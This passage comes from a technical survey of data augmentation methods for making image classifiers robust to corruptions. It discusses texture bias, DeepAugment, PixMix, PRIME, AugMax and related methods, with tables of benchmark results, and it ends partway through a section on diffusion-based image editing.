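Edge maps quadrupled the number of shape answers and slightly reduced robustness. The most robust network gave fewer shape answers than any other except the ordinary one. Mummadi and colleagues concluded that stylization works as strong data augmentation and that shape bias is a by-product. They also found that styles from other ImageNet photographs worked nearly as well as styles from paintings. Their main experiments are small, but they extended them to 200 classes and larger networks.

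Style transfer is not needed to change shape bias either. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that ordinary random cropping pushes networks towards texture, probably because a crop often cuts off part of the object's outline. ResNet-50's shape bias was 28.4% with centre crops and 19.5% with random crops. Colour distortion, blur and noise all raised shape bias. Combining these with larger crops and longer training brought it to 62.2%, but clean accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

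### Is the texture bias real?

Researchers have more recently questioned the cue-conflict test. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) point out that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so the texture class fills more of the image. They instead removed one kind of information at a time. An ordinary ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a filter smoothed away fine texture. It kept 83% when they cut the image into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces, which destroys the overall outline. With a 6-by-6 grid, which also breaks up the object's parts, it kept only 28%, while people kept 76%. They concluded that these networks depend mainly on local shape.

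However, the smoothing may have removed less of the useful information than the shuffling did. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to correct for this by estimating how much harder each distortion made it to tell the categories apart. At equal estimated damage, all five convolutional networks they tested lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, which suggests that the networks rely more on texture. But blur also removes fine edges, and the damage estimate depends on handcrafted image features that may not match what a trained network uses.

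Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that people often disagreed about which texture a cue-conflict image contained, which may explain part of the human preference for shape. They built a new test with clearer and better-balanced shapes and textures. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.77 on the original images and 0.49 on the new test.

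The strength of the texture bias depends heavily on the test. Researchers disagree less about whether ordinary convolutional networks rely on local detail. Burgert and colleagues' network performed almost as well when they scrambled the overall outline, which fits the original claim that global shape matters little. Much of the dispute is about whether to call the local detail texture or shape. Augmentation does seem to affect the balance between texture and shape. Kim and colleagues examined five ResNet-50 models trained with augmentations that disrupt texture, and found a shift towards shape on both the old test and the new one.

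### How DeepAugment makes an image

*The Many Faces of Robustness* introduced DeepAugment as a way to get more varied distortions than pixel operations such as rotation can provide. It uses two existing image-to-image networks:

- EDSR is a super-resolution network, which turns a small image into a larger and more detailed one.
- CAE is an autoencoder for image compression, which reduces an image to a compact code and reconstructs the image from it.

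Both networks normally return a picture that looks much like the input. DeepAugment damages them by changing their weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and their signals, which are the intermediate values that pass from layer to layer as a network processes an image.

The pseudocode in *The Many Faces of Robustness* goes through the training set one image at a time:

1. Load the network's original weights.
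2. Pick a random subset from a list of weight distortions and apply them. The list includes reversing the sign of weights, setting weights to zero, and flipping or transposing them.
3. Take an image and pick a random subset from a second list, of signal distortions. These include reversing the sign of randomly chosen values, flipping the signal, and applying an extra activation function (a simple formula, such as one that suppresses negative values).
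4. Pass the image through the damaged network, applying the signal distortions between its layers.
5. Save the output as a new training image with the original label.
6. Move on to the next image. With a probability of 5%, first return to step 1 and damage the weights afresh. Otherwise keep the current weights and continue from step 3.

Each new set of damaged weights starts from the original ones, so the damage does not build up. Each set lasts for 20 images on average, so one pass through ImageNet's roughly 1.2 million training images uses about 60,000 differently damaged networks. Two images processed with the same weights can still be distorted differently because the signal distortions change every time. A comment in the pseudocode describes the 5% figure as arbitrary.

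Objects in the outputs usually remain recognisable, probably because both networks consist mostly of convolutions, so each output pixel depends mainly on nearby input pixels. Damaging the filters can change colours, edges and surface patterns throughout the picture, but usually leaves the large parts of an object in place.

Running ImageNet once through EDSR and once through CAE produces two distorted copies of the dataset. The classifier trains on both copies and the original images, which triples its training set. DeepAugment generates its distorted images once, before training starts, whereas AugMix generates new ones each time an image is used. The distorted images keep the labels of the originals, as in ordinary augmentation, and DeepAugment has no consistency loss.

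The two networks in DeepAugment are EDSR, which learned to enlarge images, and CAE, which learned to compress them. The researchers wrote the lists of distortions by hand, and the method picks from them at random. Nothing in this process optimises for robustness, and the classifier's mistakes don't influence it. *The Many Faces of Robustness* describes the choice of the two networks as arbitrary and the distortions as not carefully chosen.

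### How much does it help?

The first table compares ResNet-50 models trained on the original images plus one or both distorted copies. Lower is better for all the figures, including the error on ImageNet-R's renditions.

| Distorted copies | Clean error (%) | mCE | ImageNet-R error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.9 | 76.7 | 63.9 |
| EDSR | 23.5 | 64.0 | 60.3 |
| CAE | 23.2 | 67.0 | 58.5 |
| EDSR and CAE | 23.3 | 60.4 | 57.8 |

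Either copy alone lowers the mCE by about ten points or more without reducing clean accuracy. EDSR does better on corruptions and CAE does better on renditions, so neither is the better source of distortions overall. Using both copies improves on the better single copy by 3.6 points of mCE but only 0.7 points on ImageNet-R.

It is unclear how much of this extra gain comes from having a second kind of network, because the second copy also adds more than a million distorted images and the paper has no experiment with two copies from the same network.

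A network's original task is a poor guide to which corruptions its damaged version will help with. CAE is a compression network, but training on its images did not reduce the corruption error on JPEG compression, which went from 77 to 78. Training on EDSR's images lowered it to 67. On pixelation, EDSR's images reduced the corruption error from 77 to 46, and CAE's reduced it to 63.

DeepAugment lowers the mCE further than AugMix does, and the two methods help with different corruptions. These are some of the corruption errors for ResNet-50:

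| Corruption | Ordinary | AugMix | DeepAugment | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 83 | 68 | 47 | 44 |
| Pixelation | 77 | 60 | 48 | 43 |
| Motion blur | 78 | 59 | 65 | 50 |
| Zoom blur | 80 | 64 | 76 | 61 |
| Contrast | 71 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| Mean of all 15 (mCE) | 76.7 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 53.6 |

DeepAugment is much stronger on noise and pixelation, while AugMix is stronger on motion blur, zoom blur and contrast. Combining them beats both methods on every corruption except brightness, where DeepAugment alone is one point better. AugMix alone lowers the mCE by 11.4 points and DeepAugment alone by 16.3. The combination lowers it by 23.1 points, compared with 27.7 if the gains were fully additive, so it keeps most of each method's benefit. Its error on clean images is slightly higher than with ordinary training, at 24.2% compared with 23.9%.

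The combination also reduced the mCE of a much larger network, ResNeXt-101, from 66.7 to 44.5. Pretraining the same architecture on about a billion Instagram images gave a higher mCE of 51.7.

The distortions are formally separate from ImageNet-C, since neither list contains any of the benchmark's corruptions. But nobody specified in advance what the damaged networks' outputs would look like, so it is harder than with AugMix to rule out that some of them resemble the test corruptions, especially for noise and pixelation, where the gains are large.

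### Noise2Net

DeepAugment saves the distorted images in advance because distorting them one by one during training would be too slow. Training normally handles images in batches, but passing a whole batch through one damaged network would give every image in it the same distortion.

Noise2Net is a variant of DeepAugment that solves this problem, and it uses a network that nobody has trained. The network has four blocks, each of which computes

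$$\text{Block}(x) = x + \varepsilon\, f_\Theta(x).$$

Here $x$ is the block's input, $f_\Theta$ is a small convolutional network with random weights $\Theta$, and $\varepsilon$ controls how strong the distortion is. Each block's output is the next block's input. For example, if a pixel has the value 100, the random network returns −40 for it, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, then the first block changes the pixel to 80.

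For every batch, Noise2Net draws new random weights and a new $\varepsilon$ between 0.375 and 0.75. At the start of every epoch, it changes the filter sizes and the spacing between the pixels that each filter combines.

Noise2Net uses grouped convolutions to give each image in a batch its own distortion. An ordinary convolution combines all the channels of its input, such as red, green and blue, while a grouped convolution divides the channels into groups and applies different filters to each. Noise2Net in effect stacks a batch of, say, 256 colour images into a single input with 768 channels and treats every three channels as a group, so one pass applies a different random network to each image. This is fast enough to run during training, which avoids the need to store a distorted dataset.

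On ImageNet-R, Noise2Net had an error of 57.6%, compared with 57.8% for EDSR and CAE together. The difference is about 60 of the 30,000 test images, too few to rank one above the other. On ordinary photographs from the same 200 classes, Noise2Net's error was 7.2%, compared with 7.5% for EDSR and CAE and 7.9% for standard training. Training on all three kinds of distortion reduced the ImageNet-R error to 56.0%.

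### What does it mean that an untrained network does as well?

This means that, at least for renditions, the distorting network does not need to be trained on images. EDSR and CAE are, but in DeepAugment that training may mainly help keep the output recognisable. A network with random weights would normally turn a photograph into a meaningless pattern. Noise2Net avoids this by adding the input back in at every block, so the original image is always part of the result. AugMix similarly blends the original image into its distorted versions.

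In this comparison, Noise2Net makes new distortions for every batch, while the EDSR and CAE images stay the same throughout training, so its distortions could be less useful individually but make up for this by never repeating. Training on a fixed set of Noise2Net images would be a fairer test, but the paper doesn't include one. The paper also reports Noise2Net's results on ImageNet-R but not ImageNet-C, so it is unknown whether an untrained network can match DeepAugment's 60.4 mCE.

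*The Many Faces of Robustness* interprets DeepAugment's gains on renditions as support for the texture-bias hypothesis. Paintings and toys have different textures from photographs, so a network that relies less on natural textures should recognise them better. Noise2Net fits this explanation well, because random filters change colours and fine patterns but mostly preserve the picture's layout.

However, the evidence is indirect because it consists of accuracy figures, not measurements of shape bias. Mummadi and colleagues' results suggest a different explanation, that networks benefit from seeing many variations that stay close to natural images, whether or not they come to rely more on shape. Noise2Net's success would also be expected under this explanation. Deciding between the two explanations would require an experiment like the one with edge maps, but tested on renditions.

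## Do other pictures, wider operations or worst-case mixes do better?

AugMix blends distorted copies of one image, using nine simple operations and random weights. Among later methods, PixMix blends in unrelated pictures, PRIME replaces the nine operations with much wider families of distortions, and AugMax chooses the weights that make each blend hardest for the network. PRIME improves on AugMix by a wide margin. PixMix also scores better, though only against AugMix without its consistency loss, and AugMax improves mCE on ImageNet-C by only half a point. For some of these methods, much of the lead comes from the three noise corruptions.

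### PixMix

PixMix blends training images with unrelated pictures from a mixing set. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues used 14,230 fractals (patterns that repeat at ever smaller scales) and 4,700 feature visualisations (images generated to make a neuron in a network respond as strongly as possible). They argue that these pictures add structure, such as contours and junctions, while random noise adds only disorder.

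The code makes each augmented image as follows:

1. Start with the training image. Half the time, first alter it with one random operation, such as rotation or posterising.
2. Pick a number of mixing rounds from zero to four.
3. In each round, pick a second picture, which is either a newly altered copy of the training image or a picture from the mixing set. Blend it in by addition or by multiplication.

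Every choice is random, with all options equally likely. An image therefore goes through two rounds on average, about 61% of images receive at least one picture from the mixing set, and 10% are unchanged. The result keeps the training image's label because a fractal belongs to none of the classes.

If $x$ is a pixel of the current image and $z$ the same pixel of the second picture, the two kinds of blend are

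$$a\,x + b\,z \qquad\text{and}\qquad x^a z^b.$$

The code draws $a$ and $b$ separately, so they need not add up to 1. If two pixels have values $x = 0.4$ and $z = 0.6$ on a scale from 0 to 1, with $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.6$, addition gives 0.72, brighter than either pixel, and multiplication gives 0.32, darker than either. AugMix cannot produce a pixel outside the range of its sources, because its weights always add up to 1.

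For the ImageNet comparison, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues continued training an ordinary ResNet-50 for 90 epochs with each method. The last column below gives each method's average corruption error over the 12 corruptions other than noise.

| Training | Clean error (%) | mCE | mCE without noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 23.9 | 78.2 | 78.0 |
| AutoAugment | 22.4 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| Mixup | 22.7 | 72.7 | 73.1 |
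| AugMix, no consistency loss | 22.8 | 71.0 | 71.4 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 25.4 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| PixMix | 22.6 | 65.8 | 69.3 |

PixMix lowers the mCE by 12.4 points and improves clean accuracy. On the three noise corruptions, the average corruption error falls from 79 to 52. On the four blurs it falls only from 83 to 79, and AugMix does better, at 76. Excluding the noise corruptions shrinks PixMix's lead over AugMix from 5.2 points to 2.1.

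PixMix might lose its lead on ImageNet-C if it were compared with the full AugMix method, which lowered the mCE about as much in the AugMix paper's experiments, though those used a different training setup. Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues found that PixMix also improved results on ImageNet-C-bar, renditions, calibration and anomaly detection.

They list methods that add noise-like distortions separately, because these distortions can resemble the test corruptions. One of these methods is Noise2Net, the distorting network with random weights, which *The Many Faces of Robustness* tested on renditions but not on corruptions. Noise2Net can match DeepAugment on renditions, but it does much worse on corruptions, with an mCE of 71.6 compared with 65.4 for the images from EDSR, the damaged super-resolution network.

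### Does it matter which pictures PixMix uses?

Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues tried several mixing sets on CIFAR-100. They also ran PixMix with no mixing set, so it blended each image only with altered copies of itself.

| Pictures in the mixing set | Clean error (%) | CIFAR-100-C error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, without PixMix | 21.3 | 50.0 |
| None | 19.9 | 34.1 |
| Computer-generated squares | 21.3 | 36.2 |
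| Real photographs from the web | 19.6 | 34.5 |
| Black-and-white fractals | 20.3 | 33.9 |
| Curated colour fractals | 20.3 | 32.3 |
| Feature visualisations | 21.5 | 30.3 |
| Curated fractals and feature visualisations | 20.3 | 30.5 |

The curated fractals beat real photographs on corruptions by 2.2 points, while the photographs gave the lowest clean error. Most of PixMix's benefit comes from blending images with altered copies of themselves, which accounts for 15.9 of the 19.5 points by which the full method lowers the error. Extra pictures help only if they are of the right kind. The best kinds lower the error by another three or four points, but adding photographs made no real difference and adding squares raised it.

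Feature visualisations come from trained networks, so they might pass on something those networks have learned. To check this, Hendrycks, Zou and colleagues used only visualisations from a ResNet with the same architecture and training data as the classifier. On ImageNet this gave an mCE of 64.3, slightly better than the 65.8 of the standard mixing set, so knowledge from other architectures or datasets does not explain the gain. Using only fractals as the mixing set gave an mCE of 68.2.

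### PRIME

AugMix's nine operations are a small, hand-picked sample of the ways an image can change. *PRIME* (Modas, Rade and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with three families of random distortions, which filter the image, bend it or remap its colours. Within each family, it follows the principle of maximum entropy, using the most spread-out probability distribution that meets two constraints. These set the distortion's average strength, $\sigma^2$, and its smoothness, which $K$ controls.

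Let $x(r)$ be the colour of the image at position $r = (r_1, r_2)$, where positions and colours both run from 0 to 1. A spectral distortion filters the image:

$$\omega(x) = x * (\delta + \omega').$$

The star stands for convolution, $\delta$ is the filter that leaves an image unchanged, and $\omega'$ is a $K \times K$ grid of random numbers drawn from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma^2$. The output is the original image plus a randomly filtered copy of it, much like the output of a Noise2Net block.

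A spatial distortion gives each position the colour of a point nearby:

$$\tau(x)(r) = x(r + \tau'(r)), \qquad \tau'(r) = \sum_{i^2+j^2 \le K^2} \beta_{i,j}\,\sin(\pi i r_1)\sin(\pi j r_2).$$

The coefficients $\beta_{i,j}$ are random with variance $\sigma^2/(i^2+j^2)$, so broad bends are stronger than fine ripples. The sines are zero along the edges of the image, which keeps its border in place.

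A colour distortion shifts each colour value by an amount that depends on the value itself:

$$\gamma(x)(r) = x(r) + \sum_{n=0}^{K} \beta_n \sin(\pi n\, x(r)).$$

Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5, and the only nonzero coefficients are $\beta_1 = 0.2$ and $\beta_3 = 0.1$. The sines are 1 and −1, so the new value is $0.5 + 0.2 - 0.1 = 0.6$. Modas and colleagues found it important to let $K$ be large, around 500. At such high frequencies, two almost identical colours can shift by very different amounts, which can make a smooth surface look grainy.

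PRIME chains and blends these distortions much as AugMix does. The theory does not determine how strong a distortion can be before it ruins the image, so Modas and colleagues set the limits by eye.

Their cleanest comparison uses ResNet-18 on ImageNet-100, a subset of 100 ImageNet classes:

| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy on corruptions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.0 | 49.7 |
| AugMix | 88.7 | 60.7 |
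| DeepAugment | 86.3 | 67.7 |
| PRIME | 85.9 | 71.6 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 86.5 | 73.1 |
| DeepAugment and PRIME | 84.9 | 74.9 |

PRIME scores 10.9 points higher than AugMix on corrupted images but 2.8 points lower on clean ones. On CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, its lead over AugMix is much smaller, at 1.2 and 3.3 points. On the full ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with PRIME has an mCE of 57.5 even without the consistency loss. AugMix has 65.3 and DeepAugment 60.4, but other groups trained those two models.

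### Which part of PRIME does the work?

Modas and colleagues also trained with each family of distortions separately, this time without the consistency loss. The figures are accuracies in percent on ImageNet-100 with corruptions:

| Distortions | All | Noise | Blur | Weather | Digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 49.7 | 27.3 | 48.6 | 54.8 | 62.6 |
| Spatial | 53.8 | 30.1 | 56.2 | 57.6 | 65.4 |
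| Colour | 59.9 | 67.4 | 52.6 | 54.4 | 67.1 |
| Spectral | 64.1 | 60.7 | 55.4 | 66.6 | 72.9 |
| All three | 68.8 | 78.8 | 58.3 | 66.0 | 74.8 |

Each family helps with different corruptions, which supports using a variety. Random filters help most on their own, providing about three quarters of the total gain. As with PixMix, accuracy improves most on noise, where it nearly triples even though PRIME never adds noise to an image. Modas and colleagues attribute this to blending, since an image mixed with a grainy, recoloured copy of itself looks noisy.

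The same resemblance makes the ImageNet-C result harder to interpret. For each test corruption, Modas and colleagues searched 100 augmented versions of the same picture for the closest match, using a separate network to measure similarity. On average, PRIME's closest matches were less than half as far from the corrupted images as AugMix's. Wider operations therefore cover more of the benchmark's own corruptions, so a high score is weaker evidence of robustness to corruptions that PRIME's images do not resemble.

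Modas and colleagues added a fixed set of PRIME images to ImageNet-100 before training and kept the total amount of training the same. One distorted copy of each image raised accuracy on corrupted images from 49.7% to about 65%, and four copies raised it to 67.2%. Generating new distortions throughout training raised it to 68.8%. Most of the benefit came from a single fixed copy, which may be why DeepAugment works well with images made in advance.

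### Searching for the best operations

PixMix, PRIME and AugMix all choose distortions at random. Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2018), in *AutoAugment*, had instead tried to find the best ones by search. An AutoAugment policy has five parts, each with two operations in sequence. Every operation has one of 16 types, ten strengths and 11 probabilities of use, which makes

$$(16 \times 10 \times 11)^{10} \approx 2.9 \times 10^{32}$$

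possible policies.

A controller network proposes a policy, and a small classifier trains with it. The classifier's accuracy on held-out images is the controller's reward, and reinforcement learning makes policies with high rewards more likely. After about 15,000 proposals, the search combines the five best policies into one. It took about 5,000 GPU hours for CIFAR-10 and 15,000 for ImageNet.

A year later, most of this search turned out to be unnecessary. In *RandAugment*, Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2019) pick operations at random from a list of 14 and keep only two settings: the number of operations per image, $N$, and their common strength, $M$. That leaves around a hundred combinations to try. *A Survey of Automated Data Augmentation Algorithms for Deep Learning-based Image Classification* (2022) calls RandAugment the first search-free method of its kind, although users still need to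 tune $N$ and $M$.

On ImageNet, AutoAugment and RandAugment both raised ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76.3% to 77.6%. On the larger EfficientNet-B7, RandAugment reached 85.0% and AutoAugment 84.4%. One reason may be that AutoAugment searches for its policy with a small network and few images. The best augmentation strength increases with the size of both the network and the training set, so the policy it finds can be too weak for full-scale training.

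Both methods aim for clean accuracy, so neither directly tests whether search can find augmentations that improve robustness. AutoAugment does help with corruptions, but in the PixMix comparison its mCE was 2.8 points worse than AugMix's, even though it had the lowest clean error of all the methods compared.

### AugMax

A search can also look for the images that are hardest for a network. Adversarial training repeatedly finds changes to the training images that increase the network's loss, and trains the network on the results. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to AugMix in *AugMax*. They argued that AugMix's images are diverse but too easy, and that ordinary adversarial images are hard but too similar to one another.

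AugMax still picks the operations, their strengths and the lengths of the chains at random. Only the blending weights are adversarial. If $x_{m,w}$ is AugMix's blend, with a share $m$ for the original image and weights $w$ for the three chains, AugMax looks for the values with the highest loss:

$$(m^*, w^*) = \arg\max_{m,\,w}\ \ell(f(x_{m,w}), y).$$

The network then trains to make the loss small on the original and on this hardest blend, which gives a min-max problem:

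$$\min_f\ \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac12\,\ell(f(x), y) + \tfrac12 \max_{m,\,w}\ \ell(f(x_{m,w}), y) + \lambda\,\mathrm{JS}\Big].$$

The last term is a consistency loss that compares the predictions for the original image, an ordinary AugMix image and the hardest blend. Unlike AugMix, AugMax also applies the label directly to an augmented image.

AugMax starts with random mixing weights and adjusts them in small steps that increase the loss, taking five steps on ImageNet or ten on smaller datasets. If a network classifies a rotated copy well but a solarised one badly, the steps shift weight towards the solarised copy. The images stay varied because the search can only reweight randomly generated copies.

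Making the strengths adversarial as well lowered accuracy. On CIFAR-100-C, ResNet-18 had an accuracy of 48.5% with ordinary training, 62.7% with AugMix and 64.0% with AugMax. It had 56.9% with worst-case strengths and random weights, and only 38.7% when both were worst-case. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of diversity. Another possible reason is that the worst strength for an operation often makes the object unrecognisable.

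### Why does AugMax need its own normalisation layers?

Most convolutional networks contain batch normalisation layers, which subtract each feature's average over the current batch of images and divide by its standard deviation. This works poorly when a batch contains two very different groups. Suppose a feature averages 2 on clean images and 6 on the hardest blends. In a batch with equal numbers of each, the average is 4, so the clean images come out too low and the blends too high.

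Wang and colleagues replaced these layers with a design called DuBIN, which splits the features in half. One half goes through batch normalisation with separate statistics for clean and augmented images. The other half goes through instance normalisation, which uses each image's own statistics and so removes some of the differences between blends.

They tested the parts on a Wide ResNet, averaging over three training runs. The figures are accuracies in percent:

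| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|
| AugMix, ordinary batch normalisation | 89.0 | 64.6 |
| AugMix, DuBIN | 89.7 | 65.0 |
| AugMax, separate batch statistics only | 89.6 | 65.1 |
| AugMax, DuBIN | 90.7 | 66.4 |

AugMax with DuBIN layers beats ordinary AugMix by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10-C, but adding DuBIN alone to AugMix gives 0.7 of those points. The adversarial weights and the extra loss on augmented images account for about 0.9 points on CIFAR-10-C and 1.3 on CIFAR-100-C.

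The benefit is smaller still on ImageNet. With ResNet-18, AugMix has an mCE of 83.1 and AugMax 82.6, compared with 87.5 for ordinary training. Adding DeepAugment lowers mCE to 69.3 for AugMix and 68.5 for AugMax, so the choice of distortions evidently matters much more than how hard the blends are.

### Adversarial noise training

Adversarial noise training (ANT), which Rusak and colleagues developed from their work on Gaussian noise, trains a classifier against the most harmful kind of noise. A small generator network turns random numbers into noise $\delta$ and learns to increase the classifier's loss, while the classifier learns to reduce it:

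$$\min_f \max_g\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(x+\delta), y)\big], \qquad \delta = g(z),\quad \|\delta\|_2 = \epsilon.$$

Here $g$ is the generator, $z$ is its random input, and $\epsilon$ fixes the overall size of the noise. The generator does not take the image as input and treats every pixel independently, so it cannot tailor a pattern to each picture and can only learn how often to produce offsets of each size. Against an ordinary ResNet-50, the learned noise still caused errors at less than half the size that Gaussian noise needed.

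Half of each training batch is clean, 30% has noise from the current generator, and 20% has noise from earlier versions. The earlier noise keeps the classifier from forgetting what it has learned, and without it, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 2.2 points lower.

These are the results for ResNet-50, as accuracies in percent. The AugMix model is the one that its authors released.

| Training | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-C without noise |
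|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39.2 | 42.3 |
| Gaussian noise of one strength | 49.4 | 47.1 |
| ANT | 51.1 | 47.7 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 50.4 |

ANT beats AugMix on the full benchmark but does worse than AugMix when the noise corruptions are left out. Wang and colleagues also found that AugMix beat ANT without noise on Tiny ImageNet-C, a version with smaller images, and that AugMax beat both.

ANT adds only 1.7 points over plain Gaussian noise, or 0.6 when noise corruptions are excluded. Rusak and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 from standard adversarial training, which finds a worst-case change for each image separately. That model's accuracy on ImageNet-C was 29.1%, ten points below ordinary training. Worst-case examples help with corruptions only when the adversary is tightly limited in what it can change.

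### NoisyMix

*NoisyMix* (Erichson, Lim and colleagues, 2022) combines AugMix with Mixup and random noise. It takes two training images and makes an AugMix version of each. It blends the two originals as Mixup does, either as images or as features inside the network, and adds noise to the blend. It then blends the two AugMix versions in the same proportions. The network learns to predict the blended label for the blend of originals, and a consistency loss penalises it for giving the AugMix blend a different prediction.

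The AugMix paper found that adding Mixup made AugMix worse. NoisyMix avoids this problem, perhaps because both blends contain the same two objects in the same proportions. Over five training runs per method, a Wide ResNet reached 71.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100-C with NoisyMix, compared with 66.7% with AugMix. The worst NoisyMix run scored well above the best AugMix run.

On ImageNet-C, NoisyMix has an accuracy of 52.3% and AugMix 48.3%, though the comparison uses publicly available models that were trained differently. NoisyMix trains on noise, and its lead falls from 4.0 points to 1.9 when the benchmark's noise corruptions are excluded.

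### Where does newer work stand?

Leaderboards rank complete models, so they are weak evidence about augmentation unless the architecture and training data are the same. DINOv2, a very large vision transformer trained on extra images, has the best score (28.2) on *Domain Generalization on ImageNet-C*, a public ranking by mCE. *Distilling Vision Transformers for Distortion-Robust Representation Learning* (2026) also notes that fine-tuned large pretrained models can be much more robust than models trained from scratch.

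The best ResNet-50 model on the list, a 2024 model that combines PRIME with redesigned convolution layers, scores 49.95. PRIME scores 51.3 with DeepAugment and 55.5 with the consistency loss. AugMix is near the bottom at 65.3.

The newest entry in this ranking dates from August 2024, and some later papers use tests that don't fit it. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* (2025) compares its method with AugMix, DeepAugment and NoisyMix, but on small-image datasets such as CIFAR and Tiny ImageNet. *InstructMixup* (2026), which edits the most important part of an image according to an instruction, reports gains on only two corruptions, 5.5% under Gaussian noise and 4.0% under random replacement. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) still describes augmentation as a dominant approach to corruptions, and lists newer methods that mix styles or image frequencies.

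Small differences between leading models also deserve caution. RobustBench, which tracks robustness results, once resized and cropped ImageNet-C images that were already the right size, and correcting this swapped its top two entries. In May 2022 it added another set of corruptions, partly because existing models might have overfitted to ImageNet-C.

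## Do images made by generative models add robustness?

Researchers use generative models for augmentation either to add wholly synthetic images to the training set or to edit real ones, for instance by turning a photo of a dog into a cartoon. Both methods can improve accuracy on shifted images. But the web pictures used to train a generator already include many cartoon dogs, so the gain may come from the generator's training data and not from the added variety. When experiments used real web images instead, the results were often as good or better.

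Most of these methods use diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images. To make a new image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by a class label or text prompt.

### Adding synthetic images

Synthetic images often have slightly wrong textures. *Stylized Synthetic Augmentation further improves Corruption Robustness* tries to get around this by replacing the textures through style transfer. For CIFAR, the pipeline works as follows:

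1. Take a million labelled images from a diffusion model trained on CIFAR.
2. In each epoch, draw about half the training images from this synthetic set and the rest from the real one. The total stays the same as in ordinary training.
3. Pick some images at random and repaint each in the style of one of 1,000 paintings.
4. Apply TrivialAugment, which performs one random operation, such as rotation, at a random strength. Among the synthetic images, apply it only to those that step 3 left alone.

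The style strength $\alpha$ sets how much of the stylized feature maps to mix with an image's original ones. If a feature has the value 2 before stylizing and 6 after, a strength of 0.25 gives $0.75 \times 2 + 0.25 \times 6 = 3$. Full strength worked best for real images. Synthetic images get a random strength between 0.1 and 1, because strong styles improved robustness but reduced clean accuracy.

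The best share of synthetic images was about 50% on CIFAR and 60% on Tiny ImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small images. On CIFAR, stylizing synthetic images more often than real ones also helped. The study tuned these settings on held-out training images, but the generator had trained on images from the same set. This makes synthetic data look better during tuning than it is, so the true best share may be lower.

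The next table gives a Wide ResNet's accuracy in percent. Each row is the best of three runs.

| Added to ordinary training | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100-C | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.4 | 48.8 | 62.0 | 24.6 |
| Synthetic images | 80.3 | 52.0 | 73.4 | 33.7 |
| Style transfer | 78.9 | 62.3 | 64.2 | 34.8 |
| TrivialAugment | 81.9 | 65.9 | 68.0 | 39.4 |
| Style transfer and TrivialAugment | 82.1 | 70.1 | 68.1 | 44.4 |
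| All three | 82.4 | 71.6 | 73.1 | 48.0 |

On CIFAR-100-C, most of the gain comes from style transfer and TrivialAugment. Synthetic images add 3.1 points on their own and only 1.5 when combined with the other two. They help much more on Tiny ImageNet, but the generator used there was trained on a small-image version of the full ImageNet, which has more than ten times as many training images. The synthetic images therefore probably carried information from many photographs that were not in the classifier's training set.

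The same pattern appears in the comparison with other methods, this time on the 15 standard corruptions. Random Erasing blanks out a random rectangle, much like Cutout. CIFAR-100-C-bar is the CIFAR counterpart of ImageNet-C-bar.

| Training | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | CIFAR-100-C-bar | Tiny ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AugMix | 86.6 | 63.0 | 58.3 | 36.1 |
| NoisyMix | 92.4 | 72.4 | – | 40.9 |
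| TrivialAugment, Random Erasing and noise | 91.7 | 71.2 | 61.3 | 40.3 |
| Full pipeline | 91.4 | 71.1 | 61.6 | 49.3 |
| Full pipeline, Random Erasing and noise | 92.4 | 72.9 | 62.7 | 48.4 |

On CIFAR, a few simple operations with no generative model do about as well as the full pipeline. The pipeline has a large lead only on Tiny ImageNet. It does benefit more than NoisyMix from longer training. After 600 epochs, its best versions reach 93.5% on CIFAR-10-C, 74.9% on CIFAR-100-C and 50.2% on Tiny ImageNet-C, while NoisyMix reaches 92.8%, 72.8% and 41.3%. (The paper's abstract gives 50.9% for Tiny ImageNet-C.)

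The pipeline combines well with only some other augmentations. Adding Random Erasing and noise together raised accuracy by 2.2 points on CIFAR-100-C and 1.0 on CIFAR-10-C, but lowered it by 0.8 on Tiny ImageNet-C. Mixup and CutMix together lowered both clean and corrupted accuracy on all three datasets, by up to 2.7 points. AugMix's consistency loss changed the CIFAR results by less than a point and lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet-C by 2.9 points.

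The realism of synthetic images did not reliably predict how much they improved robustness. The usual measure of realism is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the statistics of features that a pretrained network extracts from generated and real images. Lower values mean a closer match. Stylizing half of the synthetic CIFAR-100 images raised the distance from 3.3 to 13.1, yet robustness was highest with this mix.

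All of these tests use software-made corruptions. The study has no results on natural shifts.

### Editing real images by text prompt

Yuan, Pinto and colleagues (2022), in *Not Just Pretty Pictures*, did test generated images on natural shifts. Their main method edits training images with Stable Diffusion, a text-to-image model trained on captioned pictures from the web:

1. Write a prompt that names the object and a new style or setting, such as "a sketch of an elephant".
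2. Add noise to the training image, enough to hide its details but not all of its layout.
3. Let Stable Diffusion remove the noise, guided by the prompt.
4. Save the result with the original label. Repeat with other styles to get three to five edits per image.
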